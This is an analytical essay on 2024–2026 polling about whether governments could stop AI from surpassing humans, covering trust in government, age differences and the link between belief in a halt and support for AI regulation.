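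An older question by Public First handled this better by separating what a superintelligent AI would do from whether anyone will build one. In 2024, Public First asked Americans to suppose that people had developed such an AI, and then to judge what would follow. Of the respondents, 47% thought it likely that the AI would seek power for itself, and 40% thought it likely that it would actively try to destroy human civilisation. But these answers only cover what the AI would attempt, and respondents who gave them might still expect people to stop it.

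Bryson Gillette reports that 66% of respondents in the survey for the Future of Life Institute considered the possibility of AI systems becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. People can consider a possible disaster a good reason for caution without thinking it likely, so this figure is better evidence of how they weigh the risk than of how probable they think it is.

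A person can doubt that people could control superhuman AI and still believe that governments could stop anyone from building it. Controlling a superhuman system would require people to constrain something that can outplan them, whereas preventing it would require governments to constrain companies and the supply of chips. The people running those companies are no smarter than the people regulating them. Similarly, Australia has never managed to get rid of the cane toads it imported in 1935 to eat beetles, but it could have prevented the problem by refusing to let them in.

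Some people want to prevent superhuman AI mainly because they doubt it can be controlled. If Des Browne, the former British defence secretary who argues for a ban, had answered the September 2026 voter survey, he would have been counted in the 61%, along with people who think the situation is hopeless.

The same ambiguity affects how journalists describe poll results. Landymore calls respondents who are almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity "quite fatalistic". Some of them may be, but a person can be certain that a technology would be deadly and equally certain that governments could stop anyone from building it. In the same poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development.

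People who doubt that governments could prevent superhuman AI may still tend to doubt that anyone could control it afterwards. Those who think that officials are incompetent, or that people always lose control of the technology they make, have a reason to be pessimistic about both. But people who think superhuman AI would be easy to control might also doubt that governments could stop it, because they may assume that no government would have the will to do so. A pollster would have to ask the same people about both prevention and control to find out how strong these links are.

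## Whether people trust governments to act

Most Americans doubt that their government will deal with AI well. How much this tells us about whether they think it could stop AI from surpassing humans depends on whether they doubt its power to act, its will or its competence. Power is legal authority plus physical means, such as control over chips and data centers. Will is the readiness to use that power, and competence is using it well enough to get the intended result.

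The belief that governments could halt AI is mainly about their power and partly about their competence, since a ban doesn't work if officials can't enforce it. Pollsters have often asked about governments' willingness and competence to act, but almost never about their power alone.

### Will

On 13–15 May 2026, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether government policy would or would not make sure that people use AI in appropriate ways. CBS News (2026) published these results:

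| | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly will | 6% | 3% | 3% | 12% |
| Probably will | 26% | 17% | 21% | 40% |
| Probably will not | 47% | 51% | 53% | 38% |
| Certainly will not | 20% | 29% | 23% | 9% |

The question is mostly about the US government's will to act, but ensuring appropriate use also takes power and competence. The 32% who expected success must therefore think the government has enough power over how people use AI. The 67% who expected policy to fall short may doubt only its will or competence, so their answer doesn't show what they think about its power.

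The party gap suggests that many respondents were thinking about the people in office. A Republican was president, and 52% of Republicans expected the government to succeed, compared with 20% of Democrats. Both groups were judging the same government, with the same laws and budget. They may disagree a little about how much power it has, but that probably doesn't explain a 32-point gap.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to measuring only whether people think governments are willing to act. Most US voters thought that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Those voters could still think that governments are able to stop AI.

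Approval ratings are harder to interpret. The Associated Press and NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a random panel on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and Ortutay and Sanders put disapproval at 67%. Some of those who disapprove may object to his resistance to slowing AI down, which concerns his willingness to act, while others may disapprove of him on every issue.

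In the same poll, about 80% thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, so at least 47% must both think this and disapprove of the president's handling of AI.

Quinnipiac University (2026) also found in March that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 13% thought it was. Those answers are about what the government has done so far, and people could blame inadequate action on either reluctance or incompetence.

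### Competence

On 23–26 January 2026, Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters how confident they were in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Only 36% had a great deal of or some confidence, and 63% lacked confidence. The word "properly" suggests the question is about competence, because a powerful government can still regulate badly. "Ability" is more ambiguous, because voters who think no government can control AI would also report a lack of confidence.

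As in the CBS poll, the exceptions were groups that tend to support the president. Majorities of supporters of his MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who call themselves very conservative (52%) had confidence in the government, though the last two figures come from small groups of respondents and the true shares could easily be below half.

The Fox poll asked about AI's speed and about confidence in separate questions, and it didn't ask whether the speed was the reason for the lack of confidence. Since 59% thought AI was moving too quickly and 63% lacked confidence, at least 22% must have given both answers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless reports that voters overwhelmingly think AI is moving too fast for the government to regulate properly, which turns doubts about the government's competence into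 something close to a claim about its power.

RealClearPolling also describes growing doubt since 2023, when 39% had confidence. Each poll surveyed about 1,000 voters, so the margin of error on the change is about ±4 points even before weighting, and the three-point drop could be due to chance. Fox calls the view largely consistent. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the polls, so a large rise in confidence among Republicans might have offset a large fall among Democrats.

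Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports much less distrust than the Fox poll on a similar question. It found that 44% of US adults trusted their country a lot or some to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. The remaining 9% took neither side, compared with about 1% in the Fox poll. The samples and dates also differ, so the gap shouldn't be read as a change in opinion. The claim that most Americans distrust the government on AI fits the Fox result better than Pew's, in which distrust fell short of a majority.

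### The parties

Pollsters have also asked which party would handle AI better. Fox polled 1,001 registered voters on 17–20 April 2026, and NBC News polled 1,000 between 27 February and 3 March, with a margin of error of ±3.1 points.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Both or about the same | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| Fox News, April 2026 | 51% | 46% | – | – |
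| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 23% | 21% | nearly 20% | 39% |

The April poll may overstate how many people trust either party. Fox News (2026) reported figures that leave only about 3% for any answer other than the two parties, which suggests that voters had to choose one. In polls that let people reject both parties, at least a third did. Someone who picked the Democrats in April may only have thought that they would do less damage.

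In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten on each side trusted neither party. Smith (2026), in *Poll*, adds that each party scored lower on AI than either party did on any other issue in the NBC survey. The low scores could reflect the newness of the subject as much as distrust, since neither party had a settled position on AI that voters could recognise.

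These questions combine will and competence. Because they only compare the parties with each other, they don't show whether anyone thinks the preferred party would do well.

### Who people would put in charge

In a Fox poll of 1,001 registered voters on 12–15 December 2025, 61% said some part of government should oversee AI, with 26% choosing state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The technology industry was the most popular single option, at 28%, only because the government vote was split three ways.

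The options matter just as much when a poll asks which level of government should regulate AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 52% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 wanted the federal government to take the lead, while 15% wanted the states to. In the Fox poll, the states did slightly better than Congress. A third of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure, so many people may have no firm view on which level should lead.

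Americans are more likely to trust independent experts than a new federal agency to regulate AI. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents could pick up to three bodies they most trusted to do this, and 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations, each got 21%. None of the listed bodies was trusted by 17%. But experts have no authority over a company unless a government gives it to them, so people who choose them still depend on politicians to make the experts' decisions binding.

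International bodies get more support when scientists run them. In the survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans' top three choices to determine the development of superhuman AI were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. The Navigator survey mentioned the United Nations, which may have put off some people who favour international oversight but not the UN.

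British polls suggest a similar preference for outside rules over self-regulation. YouGov found that 61% of Britons favoured stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, 42% wanted independent audits before release, and 24% favoured industry self-regulation and voluntary codes. In another YouGov survey, of 2,344 British adults, only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. These results show that Britons distrust technology companies more than the government, but not that they trust ministers to write good rules.

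Distrust of companies is common in the United States too, where Gallup (2026) found that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Low confidence in government on AI may partly reflect low confidence in large institutions generally.

### National or international oversight

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) looked more closely at who Americans would trust with the most capable AI systems. The RAND researchers surveyed 2,000 US adults through the organisation's standing panel in March and April 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. They presented their results at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

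Respondents first rated how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human capability. On a ten-point scale, 48% gave it a 10 and 78% gave it at least a 6. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or none of the above.

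"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships, but only one of these is international. The other, a public-private partnership, could consist of the US government and a few American companies, so the combined figure doesn't show that most people with a preference wanted international oversight.

Sargent and colleagues then used a multinomial logit, a statistical model that estimates how people's characteristics relate to their odds of choosing each option, here compared with "none of the above". With the other factors held equal, each extra point of importance that a person gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Someone who rated monitoring 10 therefore had nearly three times the odds of someone who rated it 5. For each extra point, the odds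 of choosing the US government were about 12% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower.

People who were more concerned about Chinese leadership in AI were more likely to choose American institutions to manage the technology. Each extra point of concern was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no clear association with the odds of choosing a multinational partnership. Many Americans seem able to see AI as a race with China and still trust a group of countries to manage it. This matters for a halt because most proposals for one depend on an international agreement.

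The main uncertainty is what people meant by "none of the above", the most common answer in the survey. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion or preferring not to answer, and some people probably did use it that way, because there was no "don't know" option. But people who trust nobody on the list would also naturally choose it, as would people who think such systems should never exist and so have no reason to pick an operator.

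### From distrust to impossibility

Someone can distrust the government to regulate AI and still think governments could stop it. Suppose that 63 of 100 voters lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, as in the Fox poll. Suppose also that 35 of them think politicians won't try, 18 think officials would do it badly and 10 think the technology is beyond any government's power. Only the last 10 have given a reason that would rule out a halt. Some of the 37 voters who don't lack confidence may also think a halt is impossible, like the civil servant in the earlier table.

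When people distrust governments' willingness to act, that distrust is especially weak evidence that they think governments couldn't stop AI. Someone who complains that politicians refuse to act usually assumes that they could. The complaint can also end with the next election, while the government's power over chips and data centres stays much the same.

Doubts about governments' competence to regulate AI apply better to a halt, but only in part, because a halt requires fewer fine judgments than detailed rules do. A government that can't tell safe AI systems from dangerous ones could still ban them all, though it would need more expertise to find developers who continued in secret.

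Most of these polls also concern one government, but a lasting halt would need several. Americans who distrust Washington may still think that the United States, China and Europe could stop AI together, or that an international body would be harder for companies to capture. However, in a Fox poll of 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May, only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation, while 49% wanted it to act independently (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

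Some indirect evidence suggests that not everyone who distrusts the government considers it powerless. In that May poll, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 51% thought it should have a great deal of responsibility for AI. If the 63% who lacked confidence in January still did, at least 40% of voters both lacked confidence and considered regulation urgent. These voters probably think the government could achieve something, though some may simply want it to try. Since the question was about regulation, they may also think the government could make AI safer but couldn't stop it from surpassing humans.

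Two people the Associated Press interviewed about its September poll show how different the reasons can be. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, accused officials of making a choice, complaining that the government's approach to AI companies was "we're not going to regulate them". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said that he could do nothing to control AI and that "it's going to evolve". His answer is closer to a belief that a halt is impossible, but he was talking about his own power and might have answered differently about the government's.

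## How the answers differ by age

No known poll has asked directly whether governments could stop AI from surpassing humans, so we don't know how that belief differs by age. Pollsters have published age breakdowns only for related beliefs. The closest is the belief that something will prevent superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's autumn 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, adults under 55 were twice as likely as older adults to expect this.

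| | Prevented | Developed | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, ages 18–54 | 28% | 64% | 8% |
| Superhuman AI, 55 and over | 14% | 70% | 16% |
| Expert-level AI, ages 18–54 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Expert-level AI, 55 and over | 9% | 79% | 12% |

Most people in both age groups expected AI that surpasses humans to be developed. The answer "prevented" covered technical limits as well as government action, so younger adults may have chosen it more often because they doubt the technology, not because they have more faith in governments.

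### Whether the gap is real

Older adults were twice as likely as younger adults to give neither answer on superhuman AI, which could make them look less inclined to expect prevention than they are. But the 14-point gap barely changes when only people who gave an answer are counted: 30% of the younger group expected prevention (28 ÷ (28 + 64)), compared with 17% of the older group (14 ÷ (14 + 70)). The undecided could close the gap only if nearly all the older ones leaned towards prevention and none of the younger ones did.

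Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The margin of error on a difference between two groups is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. Bryson Gillette doesn't report the group sizes, so assume 1,200 younger adults and 800 older ones, which is roughly how the US adult population divides. The calculation is then

1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72/1,200 + 0.14 × 0.86/800) = 0.035,

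or ±3.5 points before weighting. A design effect of 1.5 would raise it to ±4.3, still far below the 14-point gap.

The six-point gap in the share expecting development is much less certain, with a margin of error of about ±5 points after weighting. The older group chose prevention less often, and undecided answers made up more of that difference than answers expecting development did.

A bigger limitation is how wide the age groups are. The younger one includes both students and people with grown-up children. Its 28% figure could hold at every age in the group, or it could average 40% among people under 35 and 16% among those aged 35 to 54. In the second case, middle-aged people would answer much like older people, and only those under 35 would differ notably from the rest.

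### Worry about AI

Perhaps younger adults expect AI to be prevented from surpassing humans because they are less worried about AI in general. Polls from 2026 give conflicting results on whether they are less worried, and the results seem to depend on how the pollster recruited respondents.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports what a random sample of Americans expected AI to do to society over the next 20 years. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked another random sample about AI's effect on the United States over ten years and about new data centres in respondents' areas. YouGov, which pays people who sign up to its panel, ran two polls for *The Economist*. On 9–11 May it asked about the pace of AI development (YouGov, 2026), and from 29 May to 1 June it asked about personal effects and data centres (YouGov,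 2026).

| Poll | Sample | Answer | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Random | AI will be bad for society | 48% (18–29) | 35% (65+) |
| Annenberg, June–July | Random | AI will be bad for the US | 47% (18–29) | 30% (65+) |
| Annenberg, June–July | Random | Opposes local data centres | 70% (18–29) | 57% (65+) |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Opt-in | AI is developing too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65+) |
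| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Opt-in | AI will be bad for me | 32% (under 45) | 38% (45+) |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Opt-in | Opposes local data centres | 50% (under 30) | 62% (30+) |

In the random samples, young adults were more negative than older people. In YouGov's, they were less negative.

Part of the age gap in Pew's poll arises because 21% of over-65s weren't sure, compared with 8% of under-30s. Without the unsure respondents, 52% of under-30s and 44% of over-65s expected harm to society, a gap of 8 points instead of 13. For Pew's question about personal effects, the same adjustment leaves almost no difference (42% and 39%).

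Annenberg's age gap is more reliable. The groups are small, with 213 people under 30 and 289 aged 65 or over, so the 17-point difference has a margin of error of about ±11 points after weighting. But leaving out respondents who were unsure barely changes the gap, and the centre found a 21-point gap in the spring. The later wave doesn't independently confirm the spring result, because 93% of the spring respondents took part again.

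The questions about data centres offer the best comparison between random and opt-in samples, because the wording was similar and the polls were only weeks apart. Overall opposition was also nearly identical, at 61% in Annenberg's survey and 60% in YouGov's. Among under-30s, however, support for local data centres was 8% in Annenberg's random sample and 32% in YouGov's opt-in sample. That 24-point difference is too large to be chance, even with groups of a few hundred people.

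Annenberg offered "neither" as an answer, and 22% of under-30s chose it. Without that option, support for data centres would have been at most 30% and opposition at least 70%. YouGov found 50% opposition, so the wording can't explain the difference.

Careless answering might explain some of this difference. If a quarter of YouGov's young respondents had clicked "support" regardless of their views, and the rest had answered like Annenberg's, the result would have been 31% support and 53% opposition, close to what YouGov found. But a quarter is well above the 15% of young opt-in respondents whom Pew found answering "yes" to most of its test questions. Young people who join paid online panels may also be friendlier to technology than others their age. In either case, the random samples probably represent young Americans better.

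Other polls of random samples mostly found the same. In April, Fox News polled registered voters and found that in every category it asked about, more voters under 30 thought AI hurt than thought it helped. One category was the country's ability to compete abroad, where voters as a whole leaned towards saying AI helped.

In Britain, YouGov found that views on human-level AI differed only slightly by age. Among people over 55, 48% expected it to make society worse, compared with 43% of those aged 18 to 34.

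### What worries young people

Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life across its two surveys, and under-30s were more negative than over-65s about all of them. The largest gap was on the environment, where 67% of under-30s and 35% of over-65s expected harm. The gap was 28 points on household utility costs, 22 on education and 19 on jobs. It was only 8 points on personal privacy, where most people in every age group expected harm.

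Research!America, which campaigns for medical research, reports a similar result from a poll by Zogby Analytics. People aged 18 to 24 were more likely than others to call AI a risk. Research!America suggests this could be because they are concerned about jobs and about data centres' use of energy and water.

Many of these concerns are about AI that already exists. Someone who fears a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on whether governments could prevent superhuman AI. Young adults could therefore be both more worried about AI and more likely to expect superhuman AI to be prevented.

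Polls on jobs disagree, and here the type of sample doesn't explain why. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that Generation Z, its youngest group, was the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which used a random panel, 75% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, compared with 84% of those aged 45 to 59. CBS News (2026) also found younger people somewhat less likely to expect losses, and suggests that they may be more familiar with AI. But in YouGov's May poll, 60% of under-30s worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on, compared with 51% of all adults. A young person may reasonably expect most jobs to survive AI and still worry about the one she is training for.

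### The pace of development

Views on the pace of AI differ less by age, and the differences also vary with the sample. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports an overall figure of 63%. The figure ranged only from 61% to 65% across age groups, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative news site that quotes Pew's report. Ortutay and Sanders report that in September's AP-NORC poll, which also used a random sample, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over.

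YouGov found the reverse in May, with older Americans the most likely to say "too fast" and a third of under-30s content with the current pace. That poll recorded almost no one as "not sure", so some undecided older people may have chosen "too fast". This can't be the whole explanation, because the AP-NORC poll also recorded almost no undecided people. In YouGov's next poll, which did record them, 28% of under-45s and 18% of older adults said the pace was about right.

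People can want AI to slow down without believing that governments could halt it. But the results on the pace of AI development make it harder to argue that young adults believe governments could stop AI from surpassing humans because they are relaxed about it.

### Why younger adults might expect prevention more

Knowledge of AI is one possible explanation for the age difference. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who scored low on the test of knowledge about AI's abilities were more likely to expect that AI would be prevented from surpassing humans, and they tended to be younger. Adults aged 55 and over made up 47% of high scorers, while 36% of low scorers were under 35.

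However, differences in test scores can explain only a small part of the 14-point age gap. If people with the same level of score were equally likely to expect prevention at any age, scores would produce a gap of only two or three points, even in the extreme case where every low scorer was under 55. With the group sizes assumed above, about 28% of older adults would then be high scorers and 72% moderate ones, and 21% of older adults would expect prevention, compared with 24% of younger adults.

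Self-rated knowledge fits the age pattern better. Younger adults, especially men, were more likely to claim working or advanced knowledge, while over half of those aged 55 and over claimed only a basic understanding. People who claimed the most knowledge were also the most likely to expect governments to stop AI from surpassing humans. But only 14% of the 55-and-over group expected this, which is lower than the figure for any level of self-rated knowledge, including the 17% for people with a basic understanding, so something else must also be lowering the older group's figure.

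Younger people also have more experience of AI. Annenberg found that 34% of over-65s had not used it in the past month, compared with 15% of under-30s. Regular users see AI make mistakes, which could make them doubt that it will ever become superhuman, but they may also see it do impressive things. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 48% of adults under 45 thought AI was already at least as good as humans at thinking and reasoning, compared with 31% of older adults. In February, YouGov (2026) found that younger adults were also more likely to trust AI. People who rate AI that highly should find it easier to believe that superhuman AI is coming, so experience could just as well make people less likely to expect that it will be prevented.

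Polls give little sign that young people trust institutions more than other adults do, which could matter because people who trust the authorities may expect them to step in. Gallup found that 30% of under-30s had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025, almost the same as the 31% for all adults. In 2026, the figures were 20% and 27%, and the share of under-30s with no trust at all had risen from 29% to 41%. These figures are about companies, though, and people who distrust companies might look to governments for protection.

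Young adults don't seem happier than older people with what the US government has done so far. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74% of under-30s and 70% of over-65s said the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap well within the margin of error. In the spring, the figures were 70% for under-30s and 73% for over-65s. People aged 30 to 49, who fall in the "younger" half of the Future of Life Institute's breakdown, were the least critical both times.

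In May, a Fox News poll found voters under 30 evenly divided over whether the United States should coordinate AI rules with other countries, while those aged 65 and over favoured it by 54% to 45%.

If people expected whatever they wanted to happen, the gap would run the other way, with older adults more likely to expect prevention. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% of adults thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only once people had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. Of these people, 45% were 55 or over. With the group sizes assumed above, about 72% of older adults and 59% of younger ones held this view.

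### Careless answers

Respondents who did not read the questions properly could have raised the younger group's figure. Bryson Gillette's panel may have been opt-in, and on opt-in panels, careless respondents are especially common among people who say they are under 30.

Careless answers could explain part of the 14-point gap between the age groups. As a rough estimate, suppose that 14% of attentive people in both groups expected prevention, and that 15% of the younger group answered at random, with half of them choosing "prevented". The younger group's result would then be 0.85 × 14% + 0.15 × 50%, or about 19%, so careless answers would account for roughly five points of the gap. To explain all of it, nearly 40% of the younger respondents would have had to answer at random, and none of the older ones. The effect would be larger if careless people mostly chose "prevented", for instance because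 of where it appeared in the list.

Pollsters can reduce the problem with attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly will get right. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on an opt-in survey of 1,007 likely voters, gave less weight to people who failed such checks. Bryson Gillette's short methodology note doesn't mention any attention checks.

The sample could be unusual even if everyone in it paid attention. Its younger adults were more favourable to superhuman AI than its older ones, and people under 35 made up 39% of those who wanted companies to develop it through normal business or as fast as possible. This pattern is closer to YouGov's opt-in results than to those from random samples. Because the questions differed, the similarity is only weak evidence that the sample is unusual, but it is a good reason to repeat the question about prevention with a random sample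 before concluding that the age gap exists among Americans generally.

### Age or generation

A single survey can't show whether people's answers change as they get older or whether each generation keeps its own view. Everyone who was 60 in 2025 was born around 1965, so data from that year alone can't separate the effect of age from the effect of generation.

Aging and generational differences would lead to different answers in future polls. People may stop expecting governments to keep AI from surpassing humans as they get older, perhaps because they have seen many governments break promises. In that case, today's 40-year-olds will answer in 2045 more like today's 60-year-olds. If the difference is between generations, today's 40-year-olds will keep their current views. For example, people who were adults when the internet spread might have learned early that technology changes faster than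 the law, and people born later might never share that belief.

Repeating the survey over many years would help separate the effects of age and generation, but events during those years, such as a disaster or a treaty, could change everyone's answers at once. Since a person's age is the survey year minus the year of birth, researchers can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and events without making an assumption about at least one of them.

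Gallup has asked the same question since 2023, and its results show how quickly events can change an age gap. These are the shares who thought that AI did more harm than good:

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |

Between 2023 and 2026, under-30s went from 10 points less negative about AI than the public as a whole to 8 points more negative. Neither ageing nor a new generation can explain most of this, because people aged 21 to 29 in 2026 were already in the under-30 adult group in 2023. Their views must have changed, or they must have reacted to events more strongly than older people did. Gallup doesn't establish which events were responsible, but the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 13 points between 2025 and 2026.

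Earlier surveys fit the same reversal. In the 2018 US survey on high-level machine intelligence, older people were more cautious than younger people. The full report, Zhang (2019), highlights differences other than age, with more support for developing such machines among men, people with high incomes and people with experience of technology. A 2023 survey likewise found that the oldest Americans were the most supportive of pausing AI. By 2026, in most surveys with random samples, young adults were at least as worried as older adults.

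These surveys asked different questions, so they can show which age group was more cautious but not how much opinion changed. In 2018, hardly anyone had used a chatbot that could write an essay, and many respondents were judging machines they knew mainly from films. Young adults today are judging tools they use for coursework, which employers may use instead of hiring them.

No comparable series tracks how many people expect AI to be prevented from surpassing humans. The Future of Life Institute's survey took place in autumn 2025, partway through the year when under-30s turned sharply against AI, so the share of them who expect prevention may have changed since. It could have fallen if their growing pessimism extends to what governments and companies will do, or risen if more of them have concluded that AI is a dangerous technology that somebody will have to stop.

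## Whether belief in a halt goes with support for regulation

Most Americans and Britons in recent polls want stricter rules for AI. It is unclear whether they are mostly people who think governments could stop AI from surpassing humans, because no known poll has asked the same people about both.

One hypothesis is that people back a policy only if they think it can work, so those who consider AI unstoppable should see little point in regulating it. The opposite hypothesis is that these people want rules all the more, because they expect to have to live with AI.

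If the first hypothesis is right, campaigners for a ban should be able to win support for regulation by convincing people that a halt is possible. If the second is right, convincing them could reduce that support, since people who think governments could stop AI whenever they liked may feel less need for rules now.

### The psychology behind each hypothesis

Psychologist Ronald Rogers set out a version of the first idea in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975). He proposed that people's motivation to protect themselves depends on how bad a threat is, how likely it is and how well the recommended response would work. In his original theory these factors multiply, so a person who thinks the response is useless has no motivation to adopt it, however frightening the threat.

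Rogers was mainly explaining how people respond to warnings about personal dangers such as smoking, which they can act on alone. Passing a law takes many people, so studies of climate policy are a closer comparison. In *Public Acceptance for Environmental Taxes* (2011), Kallbekken and Sælen surveyed Norwegians about fuel taxes and found that beliefs about whether the taxes helped the environment explained support better than beliefs about personal cost. In *Meta-analyses of Fifteen Determinants of Public Opinion About Climate Change Taxes and Laws* (2022), Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues combined studies from 33 countries and found that a policy's perceived fairness and effectiveness were among the strongest predictors of support. Support may also partly cause belief in a policy's effectiveness, because people who already like a tax have a reason to believe it works.

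Rogers's theory also partly supports the second hypothesis. People who think nobody can stop superhuman AI should consider its dangers more likely, which gives them more reason to want protection. They have no reason to support a ban they expect to fail, but they may still want safety tests to reduce the danger. The first hypothesis could therefore be right about bans and the second about rules for how companies build AI.

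Other research suggests that people come to like what they expect to happen. Before the US presidential election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave people different information about which candidate was likely to win. They report in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) that partisans found a victory for the other side less undesirable when it seemed more likely. If the same is true of AI, people who consider it unstoppable will object to it less, and the second hypothesis will be wrong.

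But the effect may depend on complete certainty. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told people about a plan to lower speed limits. People viewed the change more favourably than a comparison group if they read that it would definitely happen, but less favourably if they read that it would probably happen. People who see superhuman AI as very likely but not quite certain might similarly resist it.

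Few Americans have embraced superhuman AI so far. In the Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 survey, 67% expected someone to develop it, but Bryson Gillette reports that only 16% wanted companies to do so through normal business or as fast as possible. So at least three-quarters of those who expected superhuman AI, or 51% of the sample, did not want it developed on those terms. But they might have opposed it more strongly if they had thought it avoidable.

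### How many people want regulation

The same survey asked about several approaches to developing advanced AI, and respondents could support more than one. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe, so well over a third must have supported both, perhaps because they wanted a pause first and slow development afterwards. When asked specifically about superhuman AI, 30% thought nobody should ever develop it.

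More recent US polls have also found majorities for regulation. In YouGov's spring survey, *AI* (2026), 48% wanted much more regulation of AI, 27% wanted somewhat more, and only 4% wanted less. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The overall figure was 65% in its spring survey, a difference small enough to be chance. Quinnipiac University found 74% dissatisfied in March, up from 69% in April 2025.

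Support is lower when a question mentions a possible downside of regulation. Rutgers reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. A person can want "more" regulation than there is now without wanting strict rules, so public opinion may be much the same in the two polls, even though Rutgers found 59% and YouGov a combined 75%.

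Ortutay and Sanders report that in the September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. But CBS News found in the same month that more people wanted AI to slow down than wanted it to stop.

One explanation for this preference, the first hypothesis, is that people settle for slowing AI down because they think stopping it is impossible. But people may also want the benefits. CBS News found optimism about scientific advances from AI alongside worries, and someone who hopes for new medicines has a reason to oppose a complete stop even if governments could easily enforce one. Fear of losing a race seems a less common reason. Slightly fewer than half of adults in the Associated Press poll considered competing with China a highly important aim for the government's approach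 to AI.

British answers vary more with the policy. These results come from the January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 adults, as summarised by ControlAI:

| Policy | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory government testing of advanced models | 82% |
| Monitoring large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment | 75% |
| Licensing | 71% |
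| Prohibiting AI that could improve itself repeatedly | 63% |
| Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% |

Bans on self-improving and smarter-than-human AI got the least support, as the first hypothesis would predict if people think such bans are harder to enforce than safety tests. The 75% support for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment fits less well, because preventing escapes doesn't seem obviously easier than licensing, yet the prohibition was slightly more popular. People may instead have judged each policy by how dangerous the thing it targeted sounded.

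At least three in five supporters of the ban on smarter-than-human AI also supported monitoring large computing clusters, a way to enforce the ban. Of the whole sample, 60% supported the ban and 76% supported monitoring, so at least 36% supported both. These respondents may not have considered whether monitoring would catch a secret project.

### What the totals can prove

That last calculation works for any two questions asked of the same people. If A% hold one view and B% hold another, at least (A + B − 100)% must hold both, because there aren't enough people for the two groups to stay separate.

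If "just under two-thirds" for a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey means 64%, the smallest possible overlap with the 67% who expected superhuman AI is

64 + 67 − 100 = 31% of the sample.

At least 48% of those who wanted a pause (31 ÷ 64) therefore expected superhuman AI anyway. Only 23% of the sample expected something to prevent superhuman AI, so at least 64% of the pause's supporters ((64 − 23) ÷ 64) either expected it to be developed or weren't sure.

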